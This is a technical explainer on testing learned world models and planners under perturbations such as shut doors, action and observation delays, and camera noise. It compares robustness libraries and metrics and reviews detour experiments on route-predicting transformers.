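# Testing how learned world models cope with blocked paths, delayed actions and sensor noise

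## How a learned world model is used, and where a perturbation can enter

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or observation from the current one and an action. Robots and other agents use world models to predict the results of possible actions before carrying any of them out. Controlling machines by predicting the results of their actions goes back to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, according to Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) in *stable-worldmodel*. Engineers at that time mostly wrote the predictive equations by hand, whereas a world model learns them from recorded experience, often from camera images.

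Predictions learned this way are most reliable in situations that resemble the recordings. A robot trained among open doors will eventually encounter a closed one, a slow radio link or dust on its camera. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. They study its effects with perturbations, which are controlled changes to the observations, actions, timing, dynamics or layout during a test. The test should show whether the robot still reaches its goal and, if it doesn't, which part of the system caused the failure.

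### A robot, two doorways and a learned model

Our example is a wheeled robot in a room divided in two by a wall, with its charger on the far side. The wall has two doorways. The trip is 5 m through the left doorway, which is on the straight line to the charger, and about 8 m through the right one, which is 3 m further along the wall. At its top speed of 0.25 m per time step, the robot needs 20 steps for the left route and about 32 for the right. A ceiling camera takes one image per step. The setup is a slightly larger version of TwoRoom, a single-door task that *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses among other tests.

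The encoder E turns the camera image o_t at time t into a latent state s_t, a compact internal vector (192 numbers in LeWorldModel):

$$s_t = E(o_t)$$

The predictor P takes a latent state and an action a_t, here a small movement across the floor, and returns the latent state one step later:

$$s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$$

Feeding the predictor's output back in as its next input produces a rollout, a chain of predictions that can be extended to any length. Only the first state in the chain comes from a real image. Encoder and predictor errors therefore affect planning differently, as *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) points out. An encoder error misplaces the start or the goal, while predictor errors can build up along the rollout and change which of several plans looks best.

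The planner is the procedure that does this comparing. It receives a goal image o_g, showing the robot at the charger, and encodes it as s_g. It then looks for the action sequence A = (a_0, ..., a_{H-1}) with the lowest total cost over a horizon of H steps:

$$J(s_0, A) = c(s_0, a_0) + c(s_1, a_1) + ... + c(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

Here c measures the robot's distance from its goal after each step. LeWorldModel uses only the squared distance between the last predicted state s_H and s_g. Neither version includes a term for walls or doors, so the planner relies entirely on P's predictions to distinguish a plan that goes through an opening from one that hits a wall.

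### The cross-entropy method

With two movement values per step and a horizon of 40 steps, a plan for the doorway robot consists of 80 numbers, and nobody can try every combination. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a common planner for world models, searches by repeated sampling:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) that has its own mean and spread for each of the 80 numbers. At the start the means are zero and the spread is wide.
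2. Roll each sequence out through the predictor, beginning at the latent state of the current image.
3. Score each rollout by its cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and refit the distribution to them, so that its means and spreads match theirs.
5. Draw 300 new sequences from the refitted distribution and repeat, 30 rounds in all.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives these settings for DINO-WM, a well-known latent world model, on a block-pushing task. The settings result in 9,000 rollouts each time the planner runs.

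In the doorway example, most of the first 300 sequences stay on the near side of the wall. A few drift toward the left doorway and end closer to the charger. The next batch is sampled around those few, some of its sequences get through the doorway, and the spread shrinks over later rounds. The search can also fail for a reason unrelated to the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a version of CEM that returns the mean of the final distribution. If half of the surviving sequences go left and half go right, their mean leads into the wall between the doorways. Later rounds usually settle on one route because it scores better, but this isn't guaranteed.

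### Replanning

A 40-step plan uses 40 predictions in a row. To keep errors from accumulating, most systems execute only the first few actions, take a new image, encode it and plan again. This is replanning, which control engineers call model predictive control. If a wheel slips and the robot ends up 10 cm off course, the next image shows the error and the next plan starts from the robot's actual position.

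Replanning helps less when the predictor repeats the same error. If it treats a closed door as open, each new plan leads to the same closed door. The robot also cannot see changes that happen between images. If it executes five actions per plan and the door shuts just after the camera takes a picture, the robot travels up to 1.25 m on a plan that assumes the door is still open. In *LIBERO-MAX*, a benchmark in which the scene changes during a task, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) count the leftover actions that run before a new observation arrives and call this number stale-action exposure.

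### Testing predictions and testing behaviour

A policy takes in an observation and outputs actions. A world model takes in a state and actions proposed by something else, and predicts what follows, so it is "not itself a policy", as *stable-worldmodel* (Maes et al.) puts it. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) writes both as conditional probabilities, with actions as the outcome in the policy and as part of the condition in the world model. Many current robots run on a policy alone, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and a written instruction to actions. The doorway robot has a policy only once its world model is joined to a planner.

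An open-loop test evaluates the world model on a recorded drive, without moving the robot. The model encodes the image at time t and predicts the result of the recorded action, and the test measures how far this prediction lies from the encoding of the image that actually came next. In a closed-loop test, the robot plans with the model and drives, and the test checks whether it arrives. Usage of these terms varies. In *World-in-World* (2025), the loop closes through an environment in which the agent acts. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses "closed loop" when a policy acts on images or states that the model itself has generated, with no outside environment.

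A model can score well on recorded data and still make errors that matter for planning. Recorded drives contain thousands of steps across open floor and perhaps none in which the robot pushes against a closed door, so a model that predicts the robot will pass through closed doors would score almost perfectly on them. But a planner compares the predicted outcomes of actions the robot never took. Yu and colleagues call this the difference between observational and interventional prediction, and they recall an old lesson from model-based reinforcement learning, that optimization favors actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. When the left door is shut, such a model still predicts that the robot can take the shortcut through it, and the planner will tend to choose that route because it ranks above the other plans.

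### Five points of entry

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, a robustness benchmark for VLAs, sort perturbations by the place where they enter the control loop. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) does something similar with three "disruptors", for observations, actions and the environment. The same principle gives five points of entry for the doorway robot. (Software libraries now supply many such changes ready-made.)

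| Point of entry | Doorway example | What goes wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Dust or noise on the ceiling camera | The encoder places the robot, or a door, in the wrong spot |
| Observation timing | The image arrives three steps late | The planner starts from where the robot used to be |
| Action | The wheels execute a weaker, noisier or later command than the planner chose | The robot leaves the predicted path |
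| Dynamics | A wet floor makes the wheels slip | The right command has a different effect from the one in training |
| Layout | Somebody shuts the left door | The predictor may continue the path through it |

A perturbation's label depends on where it is introduced, even if its effects spread. For example, shutting a door counts as a layout change even though it also changes the camera image, because the image still shows the room accurately. The encoder may or may not register the difference. Dust on the lens is a different kind of perturbation because it distorts the image without changing the room. The two also need different remedies, since a cleaner image doesn't help a predictor that has never learned how a shut door affects movement.

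Observation delays and action delays are easy to confuse. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) defines them separately. Under an observation delay of k steps, the agent sees the state from time t − k at time t. Under an action delay of k steps, the agent sees the current state, but the action it selects at time t takes effect at time t + k.

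Suppose the robot is driving along the wall and has to turn into a doorway 0.9 m wide. If either its observations or its actions are delayed by three steps, a turn meant for the middle of the doorway comes 0.75 m too late, and the robot hits the wall beyond it. The error is the same because, as Sintes and colleagues prove, the action taking effect at time t can draw on the same information under either kind of delay. For a delay of k steps, that information is the observations up to t − k and the agent's own actions up to t − 1, provided that the first k actions also rest on the same information. The two kinds of delay add up, according to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) also includes the time spent computing the decision in the sum.

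A planner that knows the delay can use this result by applying the predictor k times to the actions already sent but not yet carried out, then planning from the predicted state. But the proof concerns what an ideal controller could achieve. A given program may correct for late images and ignore late commands, so a test report should state which delay the testers applied.

### Success rate, retention ratio and paired tests

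The basic measure is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the robot completes the task. It depends on how far away the goal is and how many steps the robot may take, so *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) gives both with every planning result. The clean condition is the same test without the perturbation. Severity is the strength of the perturbation on a stated scale, such as the number of steps of delay. The retention ratio, which Chen and colleagues call relative robustness, is the success rate under perturbation divided by the clean success rate.

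In a paired test, each perturbed episode has a clean twin with the same start, goal and random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events). Suppose the doorway robot runs 100 such pairs, a round number for easy arithmetic and no advice on sample size:

| | Perturbed: success | Perturbed: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: success | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Clean: failure | 4 | 16 | 20 |
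| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The success rate falls from 80% to 60%, so the retention ratio is 60/80, or 75%. A much weaker robot that drops from 20% to 15% has the same ratio, so reports should always give both rates alongside the ratio.

Comparing the paired episodes also shows gains and losses that partly cancel out in the totals. The robot kept 56 of its 80 clean successes, or 70%, and lost 24. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks with execution failures, calls this stricter measure conditional robustness. The retention ratio is higher because it also counts four episodes that changed from failure to success. Shutting the left door can cause such a change, for instance, by preventing CEM from hovering between two doorways and settling on the wall.

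Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Some starts are harder than others, so if the clean and perturbed runs used different starts, chance differences in difficulty would make the perturbation's effect harder to measure. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) shows that when two robots run on the same seeds, subtracting their scores cancels the difficulty they share. With a perturbation, the difficulty cancels only partly, since a start right in front of the left doorway is easy with the door open and awkward with it shut. When the change comes halfway through an episode, equal seeds may not be enough to ensure that both runs reach it with the same history. Zhang and colleagues ensure this by replaying the clean run's exact actions up to the moment of the change.

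Each pair also needs a record of exposure, meaning whether the perturbation reached the information or action that the planner used. If the left door shuts after the robot has gone through it, the episode counts as a success under perturbation but doesn't show how the robot copes with shut doors.

### Model, planner or impossible task

Some of the 40 perturbed failures in the table may reflect an unreachable goal rather than a fault in the world model. If both doors are shut, no robot can get through. If only the left door is shut, the detour takes 32 steps, which is too many under a 25-step limit. Testers often take the start and goal from one recorded drive, which guarantees that a route exists, as Maes and colleagues note in *stable-worldmodel*. This guarantee applies only to the room as it was during the recording, so after shutting a door, the tester has to check again that the goal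 can be reached, for example with an ordinary route search on the true map.

For the rest, Yin and colleagues offer a useful piece of bookkeeping. They define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same world model, cost and computing budget, without outside knowledge. Whatever the actual planner adds on top is search error:

$$failure rate = model error + search error$$

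Nobody can try every planner, but one better planner is enough to set a bound. If the first planner fails in 40 of the 100 perturbed episodes and a second fails in 25, search error accounts for at least 15 percentage points and model error for at most 25. This definition counts impossible tasks as model error, since no planner can avoid failing them. So if the route search finds ten episodes with no open route, at most 15 points remain for the model and its cost function.

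Another check keeps the planner but replaces the learned model with the true simulator, known as oracle dynamics, so that the planner works with perfect predictions. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which describes an early system that ran CEM on a learned latent state, cites CEM's success with the true dynamics as one reason for choosing it. If the doorway robot still fails with oracle dynamics on a solvable task, better predictions will not fix the failure. A short horizon can cause this. For example, a planner might look only ten steps ahead and score plans by their final straight-line distance to the charger. With the left door shut, a robot waiting there is 2.5 m from the charger. The first ten steps of the detour always end further away, so the planner keeps the robot where it is, although it predicts each move correctly. The simulator must also include the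 perturbation, in this case the shut door, or its predictions will not match the room being tested.

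## What perturbation libraries change, and how

A simulated environment usually has two main functions. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` carries out one action and returns the next observation, a reward and some extra information. A perturbation library adds a wrapper, which is a layer of code around the environment with the same two functions. The planner calls the wrapper as it would call the environment, and the wrapper applies the perturbation between the two. Testers can therefore run the same planner and world model with and without the wrapper, as a paired test requires.

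### Three wrappers for the doorway robot

An observation wrapper lets the environment take its step and changes the image on the way back. This one adds noise to the ceiling camera:

```
step(action):
    image, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
    noise = one random draw per pixel, mean 0, spread sigma
    return clip(image + noise, 0, 255), reward, done, info
```

The wrapper also has to add noise to the image that `reset` returns, or the robot will make its first plan from a clean image. The goal image usually comes from a file and bypasses the wrapper, so it stays clean. This suits a test in which dust settles on the lens after someone took the goal picture, but a tester who wants both images noisy has to add noise to the goal separately.

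An action wrapper changes the command before the environment receives it. Here it delays every command by k steps:

```
reset():
    waiting = k copies of "stand still"
    return env.reset()

step(action):
    append action to the end of waiting
    return env.step(first item removed from waiting)
```

An environment wrapper leaves observations and actions alone and changes the simulated world, in this case by shutting the left door at a chosen time:

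```
reset():
    t = 0
    env.open_door("left")
    return env.reset()

step(action):
    if t == t_shut: env.close_door("left")
    t = t + 1
    return env.step(action)
```

The noise wrapper works with any environment that returns an image, but the door wrapper works only if the simulator has doors and a function that closes them. This is probably why libraries offer many kinds of noise and hardly any ways to block a path.

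### Robust-Gymnasium: state, reward, action and environment

Robust-Gymnasium is a library of more than sixty simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Robust Gymnasium* describes its disruptors as functions. If x_t is the true state of the environment at time t (as opposed to the latent state s_t), one step runs as follows:

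$$\tilde{x}_t = D_s(x_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}_t), \quad \tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t), \quad x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \tilde{a}_t)$$

The observation disruptor D_s alters what the agent sees, the policy π selects an action, and the action disruptor D_a alters that action before the environment executes it. The next state depends on the true state x_t, so a noisy observation can do harm only by changing the agent's action. The environment disruptor replaces P, the rule for how the world changes, and can also replace the reward rule.

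Another function, D_r, alters the reward that the agent observes. This would make no difference when testing the doorway robot, because its planner scores plans by their distance from the goal image and doesn't use rewards. It could matter during training, if a world model is learning to predict rewards.

The library also distinguishes several modes. In the random mode, a disruptor adds draws from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. In the adversarial mode, an opponent picks the change that should hurt the agent most, within set limits. One of the supplied opponents is a large language model, which receives the current state and the last two rewards and returns a falsified state. In the developers' test on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the language model's changes reduced the reward more than uniform noise with the same limits did, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks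 every 500. Such a test doesn't estimate how often such a fault would occur in use. It doesn't establish the worst case either, since a better opponent might find a more harmful change.

For changes to the environment, Robust-Gymnasium's documentation page *Disruptor Modules* lists two modes. A tester can set the environment to fixed values within a prescribed range, or choose a "semantic domain shift", meaning a similar task with a difference such as a new goal. The paper divides environment changes into those to the robot's own body and those to its surroundings. In its examples, a one-legged hopping robot's torso length varies between 0.3 and 0.5, Ant's gravity varies from the normal 9.81 to about twice that, and a second robot arm can get in the way of the first. The paper's main text extends the adversarial mode to every disruptor, but the documentation restricts it to observations and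 actions.

Users choose whether a disruptor acts at every step, at intervals, or once per episode, and whether it acts during training or only afterwards. Disruption that starts only after training is the relevant test for unforeseen faults. In experiments with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 hurt performance most in this case.

The documentation's example code for Ant shows why testers should read a disruptor's code before relying on it. The code draws one random number per perturbed step and adds it to every entry of the action, or to all 27 entries of the observation. Independent noise would need a separate draw for each entry. On the doorway robot, a shared draw would change the sideways and forward movement by the same amount, so the error would always lie along one diagonal of the room. The branch for uniform noise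 on the state also uses the variable `observation` before giving it a value, so Python would stop with an error.

Testers should also check that changes to the dynamics take effect. Robust-Gymnasium's *Environment Disruptor* writes random values for joint damping and friction into the robot's model file. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind these tasks, reads that file when it builds a simulation, so a tester should print the damping from the running simulation to confirm that it has the new value.

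### World-model-eval-lab: removing actions from the queue

Robust-Gymnasium's examples assume a policy that chooses a fresh action at every step. Planners with world models often return several actions at once. World-model-eval-lab, an independent project that Denis Hamon publishes on GitHub, keeps them in a queue, and its test program executes one or more of them before replanning. The perturbation library dates from April 2026, according to the project's home page, *Evaluating world models like they will ship*. *Metric Taxonomy*, part of the same documentation, describes its classes:

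- `EnvPerturbation` calls the environment's own `perturb()` function. Whoever programs the environment decides what that function does, so it could shut a door, change the friction or do nothing.
- `DropNextActions(k)` removes the next k actions from the queue, as a stand-in for a motor that misses commands.
- `CompositePerturbation` applies several perturbations one after the other.

Removing an action from a queue differs from sending the motor an empty command. Suppose the queue holds three moves along the wall followed by two moves through the doorway. `DropNextActions(2)` deletes the first two, so the robot makes one move along the wall and turns 0.5 m too early. Replacing those two moves with empty commands would make the robot turn at the same wrong place, but after standing still for two steps. The lost time matters if a door is about to close, and it matters more for a machine that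 keeps moving without power, such as a swinging arm.

The project also measures "perturbation recovery", the success rate among episodes that the perturbation reached. Since version 0.3.1, the calculation has included a simple check for this, leaving out episodes that succeeded before the perturbation was due. The example in *Metric Taxonomy* is confusing because its recovery rate doesn't match this definition. It gives a baseline success rate of 0.87, a success rate of 0.61 under perturbation and a recovery rate of 0.70, which is a retention ratio (0.61 divided by 0.87).

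*Reading a Scorecard*, the project's guide for people deciding whether to deploy a model, recommends asking for tests with blocked paths, delayed actions and sensor noise. The supplied classes only partly cover these tests. They include no delay or noise class, and whether they can block a path depends on what `perturb()` does.

### NRTK: camera faults from optics

NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, modifies only images. People mainly use it to test object detectors, but an observation wrapper can pass each camera image through it before the encoder receives the image. NRTK's *Implementations* lists simple edits, such as Gaussian noise, brightness and rotation, alongside models of physical faults. Several of these models use an optical transfer function, which describes how much contrast remains at each level of detail. An out-of-focus lens, for example, preserves large shapes but loses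 thin edges.

The perturber for camera vibration takes the typical angular movement in the horizontal and vertical directions and blurs the image accordingly. NRTK's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk* illustrates light, medium and heavy vibration with 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.001 radians in one direction. Those labels do not apply to every camera, so the tester has to choose the severity based on the camera's resolution and its distance from the scene. If the doorway robot's camera hangs 3 m above the floor and each pixel covers 4 cm, the "heavy" setting would shift the view by 3 mm, less than a tenth of a pixel. At a distance of 1 km, the same angle corresponds to 1 m.

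Other perturbers imitate haze, air turbulence, poor exposure, lens distortion and water on the lens. NRTK's *Environment Perturbers* gives their settings. The haze perturber can use a depth map to fade distant objects more than near ones. The water model has settings for the number and size of the drops and for the refractive indices of air and water, which determine how a drop bends light. NRTK also includes "factories" that step through a range of values, so a tester can produce a severity scale from one perturber.

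These tools process one image at a time, while a robot sees a sequence. Electronic noise should change with every image, but a water drop on the lens stays in place for a while. If the wrapper draws new drops at each step, the spots flicker as they never would on a real wet lens, and a model that uses several past images might filter them out more easily. The wrapper should therefore keep the same drops for the whole episode or move them slowly.

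### History: two suites from 2020 and 2021

Most of these perturbations predate current world models. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL Suite, which adds faults to simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or walking. Users can delay actions, observations and rewards by a whole number of steps. They can also combine these delays (Google, *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, 2020).

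In the suite, dropped values become zero for a set time, while stuck values keep their last reading or command. The doorway robot stands still if a command is dropped, but if a command is stuck it keeps driving in the old direction, possibly past the doorway. The suite also changes physical quantities between episodes on a schedule, such as a random walk.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested action and observation delays of up to 20 steps. They generally trained and tested agents under the same conditions, so their results show how well an agent can learn to handle a fault. The results are weaker evidence of how well a model handles a fault that was absent from its training.

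*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changed the camera position, the colours of objects and the background, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It made the changes just before the simulator drew the image and left the physics as it was. Agents trained without distractions coped best with new colours. The top methods lost half their score at a colour severity of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the camera position. Blending less than 10% of an unfamiliar video into the background had the same effect. All three distractions together lowered scores more than multiplying their separate effects would predict, so testing them separately can make a system look safer than it is.

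### Which library covers what

The table compares the documented options. "No" means the documentation lists no ready-made option, although a tester can usually write a wrapper to add one.

| Perturbation | Robust-Gymnasium | world-model-eval-lab | NRTK | Real-World RL Suite (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | Partly: configurable mazes and an obstructing robot arm, but no switch that closes a passage | Only through the environment's `perturb()` | No | No |
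| Action delay | No | No | No | Yes, in whole steps |
| Dropped actions | No | Yes, removed from the queue | No | Yes, set to zero |
| Observation delay | No | No | No | Yes, in whole steps |
| Sensor noise | Yes, on the observed state | Only through `perturb()` | Yes, on images | Yes, on the observed values |
| Changed dynamics | Yes, including gravity, wind, friction and body shape | Only through `perturb()` | No | Yes, between episodes |

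The oldest of the four libraries is the only one with built-in delays. *Robust Gymnasium* mentions time delays as one reason for having an observation disruptor, but the library's *Action Disruptor* and observation code offer only Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a constant shift. The Distracting Control Suite has none of the six perturbations, since moving the camera or replacing the background changes the scene's appearance without adding sensor noise.

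None of these libraries includes a general way to close a route. Two more recent projects come closer. *World Model Research Made Simple* describes stable-worldmodel, which has environments whose colours, shapes and physics users can change. Sinha's *MapShift* presents a benchmark that can alter the connections between places after an agent has explored them. For the doorway robot, a tester would still have to combine a hand-written door wrapper, a delay queue like the one above, and NRTK for the camera.

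### A dropped action that never mattered

A perturbation can run without an error message and still have no effect. Suppose the doorway robot's planner returns five actions and the robot replans after the first. A tester wants to simulate one lost command and writes:

```
queue = planner.plan(image)                # a10, a11, a12, a13, a14
image = env.step(remove first from queue)  # the robot executes a10
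remove first from queue                    # the "lost" command, a11
queue = planner.plan(image)                # b11, b12, b13, b14, b15
image = env.step(remove first from queue)  # the robot executes b11
```

Because the planner was going to replace a11 with b11 anyway, the robot moves exactly as it does in the clean twin. The retention ratio is therefore 100%, even though no fault occurred.

A partial version of the error is harder to notice. If the robot executes all five actions before replanning, and the tester deletes "the next five" after a randomly chosen action, the queue holds between zero and four actions at that moment. The deletion therefore removes two commands on average, although the tester will report a severity of five. Emptying the queue also makes the planner use a new image sooner, which may help the robot.

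Success rates alone do not show whether a perturbation took effect. In the Acrobot experiment in *Counterfactual Planning Gap*, a planner with oracle dynamics succeeded in 88% of clean episodes and 90% of episodes with one dropped action. The rates could be this close because losing one command is harmless, or because the drop never changed the action that was executed. To distinguish these cases, the wrapper should sit directly in front of `env.step`, replace the command there (with "stand still", for example) and record both the chosen and the executed action. If the two actions are identical at the time of the fault, the fault had no effect on that episode.

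### Noise on the wrong scale

Camera images usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Before encoding an image, many programs divide by 255, subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation. With a typical average of 0.485 and standard deviation of 0.229, the result runs from about −2.1 to 2.2. The same noise setting therefore distorts the image by a different amount at each stage.

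Suppose a tester wants noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels, which produces a visible but moderate grain. That is 10/255, or about 0.039, on the scale from 0 to 1, and 0.039/0.229, or about 0.17, on the normalised scale.

| Noise setting | Where the program adds it | Actual noise in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Original image | 10 |
| 10 | After normalisation | about 584 |
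| 0.039 | After normalisation | about 2.3 |

The 584-level mistake destroys the image, so every episode fails and somebody will probably notice. The 2.3-level mistake is more dangerous because the robot keeps working, and the report then overstates the noise the robot tolerated by more than a factor of four.

Clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 also distorts the image, even with the noise set to zero. It turns every pixel darker than average into the same grey and the brightest pixels into another single shade. Adding noise directly to 8-bit values can make them wrap around. For example, 250 plus 10 can become 4, which turns a nearly white pixel nearly black.

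The safe order is to convert the original image to floating-point numbers, add the noise, clip to 0–255 and then normalise. Two checks catch most mistakes. A run with severity zero should give the encoder exactly the same input as the clean condition. At any other severity, the tester can save a few image pairs and measure the standard deviation of their difference, which should be close to the intended 10 levels, or slightly less if clipping has cut off extreme values.

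## Forced detours in Manhattan: route-predicting transformers

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest widely reported detour tests. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to write driving directions for Manhattan, then forced the models off their chosen routes. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, or just over two exits per intersection.

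Each route is a list of symbols: the start, the destination, one of eight compass directions for each step, and an end marker. The model learns to predict the next symbol. To produce a new route, it receives a start and a destination, predicts the first direction, adds it to the list and predicts the next one. It never receives a map or the car's current position, so it has to infer where the car is from the directions so far.

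The models differed mainly in their training routes:

| Training routes | How the researchers made them | Number of routes | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest routes after randomly lengthening streets, as a stand-in for traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
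| Random walks | A random legal turn at every intersection | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

When given starts and destinations that were not paired in training, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. A route was valid if every turn was legal and it ended at the destination. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Such a transformer is closer to a policy than to the doorway robot's world model, because it outputs the turns itself, without a planner to compare alternatives. Vafa and colleagues asked whether its routes still imply a correct street map. They call this implied map the model's world model.

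### Compression and distinction

A common test for such a map counts how often the model's most likely next turn is legal. All three models scored nearly 100%, but a model can pass this test while having learned very little. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

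Their own two metrics look further ahead than one turn. Consider a town with six intersections and one-way streets:

```
1 → 2 → 3
↓   ↓
4 → 5 → 6
```

A car is travelling from intersection 1 to intersection 6. The routes "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to intersection 5, so the same moves are legal after both. A model that allows "east" after the first route but not after the second makes a compression error, because it treats one place as two.

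The route "east" leads to place 2, and the route "south" leads to place 4. Driving east is legal at both, so a model that predicts "east" passes the next-turn check even if it confuses the two places. However, "east, east" is possible from 4 but runs into a dead end from 2. A model that allows it from both places makes a distinction error. Distinction recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

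For Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues had to work with samples. In the compression test, they took two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, then had the model continue the first route in 30 ways. The pair failed if any turn in those continuations had a probability below 1% after the second route.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
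|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The compression score depends heavily on the 1% threshold. In a smaller run with the random-walk model, the score was 16% at a threshold of 10% and 99% at a threshold of one in a million. But at the lower threshold, almost every turn counted as allowed, so distinction recall dropped to 11%.

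Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their drawing program added a false street only where a route made no sense without one. The map still had many impossible streets, some of which would have needed flyovers over others. When the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had learned an incoherent map and that its mistakes weren't just occasional random errors.

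### The detour test

In the detour test, a program overrides the model's turns. At each step, with a fixed probability, it discards the model's choice and substitutes another turn that is legal at that intersection. A random detour takes any legal turn, while an adversarial detour takes the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The substituted turn goes into the list of turns, so the model has the information it needs to keep track of the car. The program also makes sure that the car can still reach its destination within the limit of 100 steps. The table gives the share of valid routes at each detour probability:

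| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

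The 1% detour probability applies to every turn. The shortest-path routes set aside for validation average about 39 turns, so around 32% of such routes would include at least one detour (1 − 0.99³⁹). The success rate fell by a similar amount, 30 percentage points, to 69%. The comparison is rough because the 69% has a standard error of 5 points, but it suggests that a single detour was nearly always enough to make the shortest-path model fail.

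The random-walk model, by contrast, still produced valid routes 74% of the time when the program overrode three turns in four, probably because its training routes were full of wrong turns. A shortest route never contains one, so a single detour creates a list of turns unlike anything the shortest-path model has seen. Model size and length of training don't explain the gap, because the noisy-shortest-path model is as large as the random-walk model and processed more symbols in training, yet it did no better than the small shortest-path model.

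Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. With 1% random detours, a model trained on championship games finished 66% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 99% for a model trained on computer-generated games.

The random-walk model is robust to detours but inefficient. It imitates its training data, and when it samples turns according to their probabilities, its successful routes are several times longer than necessary.

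Press accounts described a different experiment. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), the researchers "closed some streets and added detours", and Vafa spoke of what happens "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real-world use, scientists warn* repeated this account and wrongly attributed the directions to large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models were transformers that Vafa and colleagues had trained from scratch only on routes. GPT-4 took part only in a separate test with seating puzzles.

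The test changed the model's actions but left every street on the map open. In the doorway example, this is like someone pushing the robot toward the right doorway while the left one stays open. The map the model learned in training remains correct, and the model only has to find its way from an unexpected place. If a street really closed, the model would also have to detect the closure and retain that information for when it returned to the same corner. Experiments with mazes and warehouses in which passages close test this ability directly.

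### Longer training and next-latent prediction

Vafa and colleagues trained the random-walk model on its data only once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that performance had not leveled off after one pass, so they trained on the same data six times. They also tested their own training method, NextLat.

An ordinary transformer can look back at the whole list of turns whenever it makes a prediction. It therefore has no particular reason to keep a compact summary of where the car is. NextLat adds a small network p during training, which has to predict the transformer's next internal vector from the current one and the next symbol:

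$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

h_t is the vector in the transformer's last layer after t symbols, and x_{t+1} is the next symbol, usually a turn. The equation has the same form as the doorway robot's predictor, with the turn as the action. Training penalises the difference between the predicted vector and the actual one, which encourages h_t to contain everything needed for later predictions. The transformer can produce routes without the small network.

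Teoh and colleagues compared NextLat with ordinary training and with two methods that predict several turns ahead:

| Training method | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-symbol prediction | 97.0% | 85% | 65% |
| Multi-token prediction | 98.1% | 95% | 64% |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 97.1% | 87% | 32% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95% | 71% |

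NextLat scored ten points higher than ordinary training under detours, but multi-token prediction did equally well without predicting internal vectors. The table also gives some evidence against a link between compression scores and detour performance, since joint multi-token prediction has by far the lowest compression score and still handles detours slightly better than the ordinary transformer.

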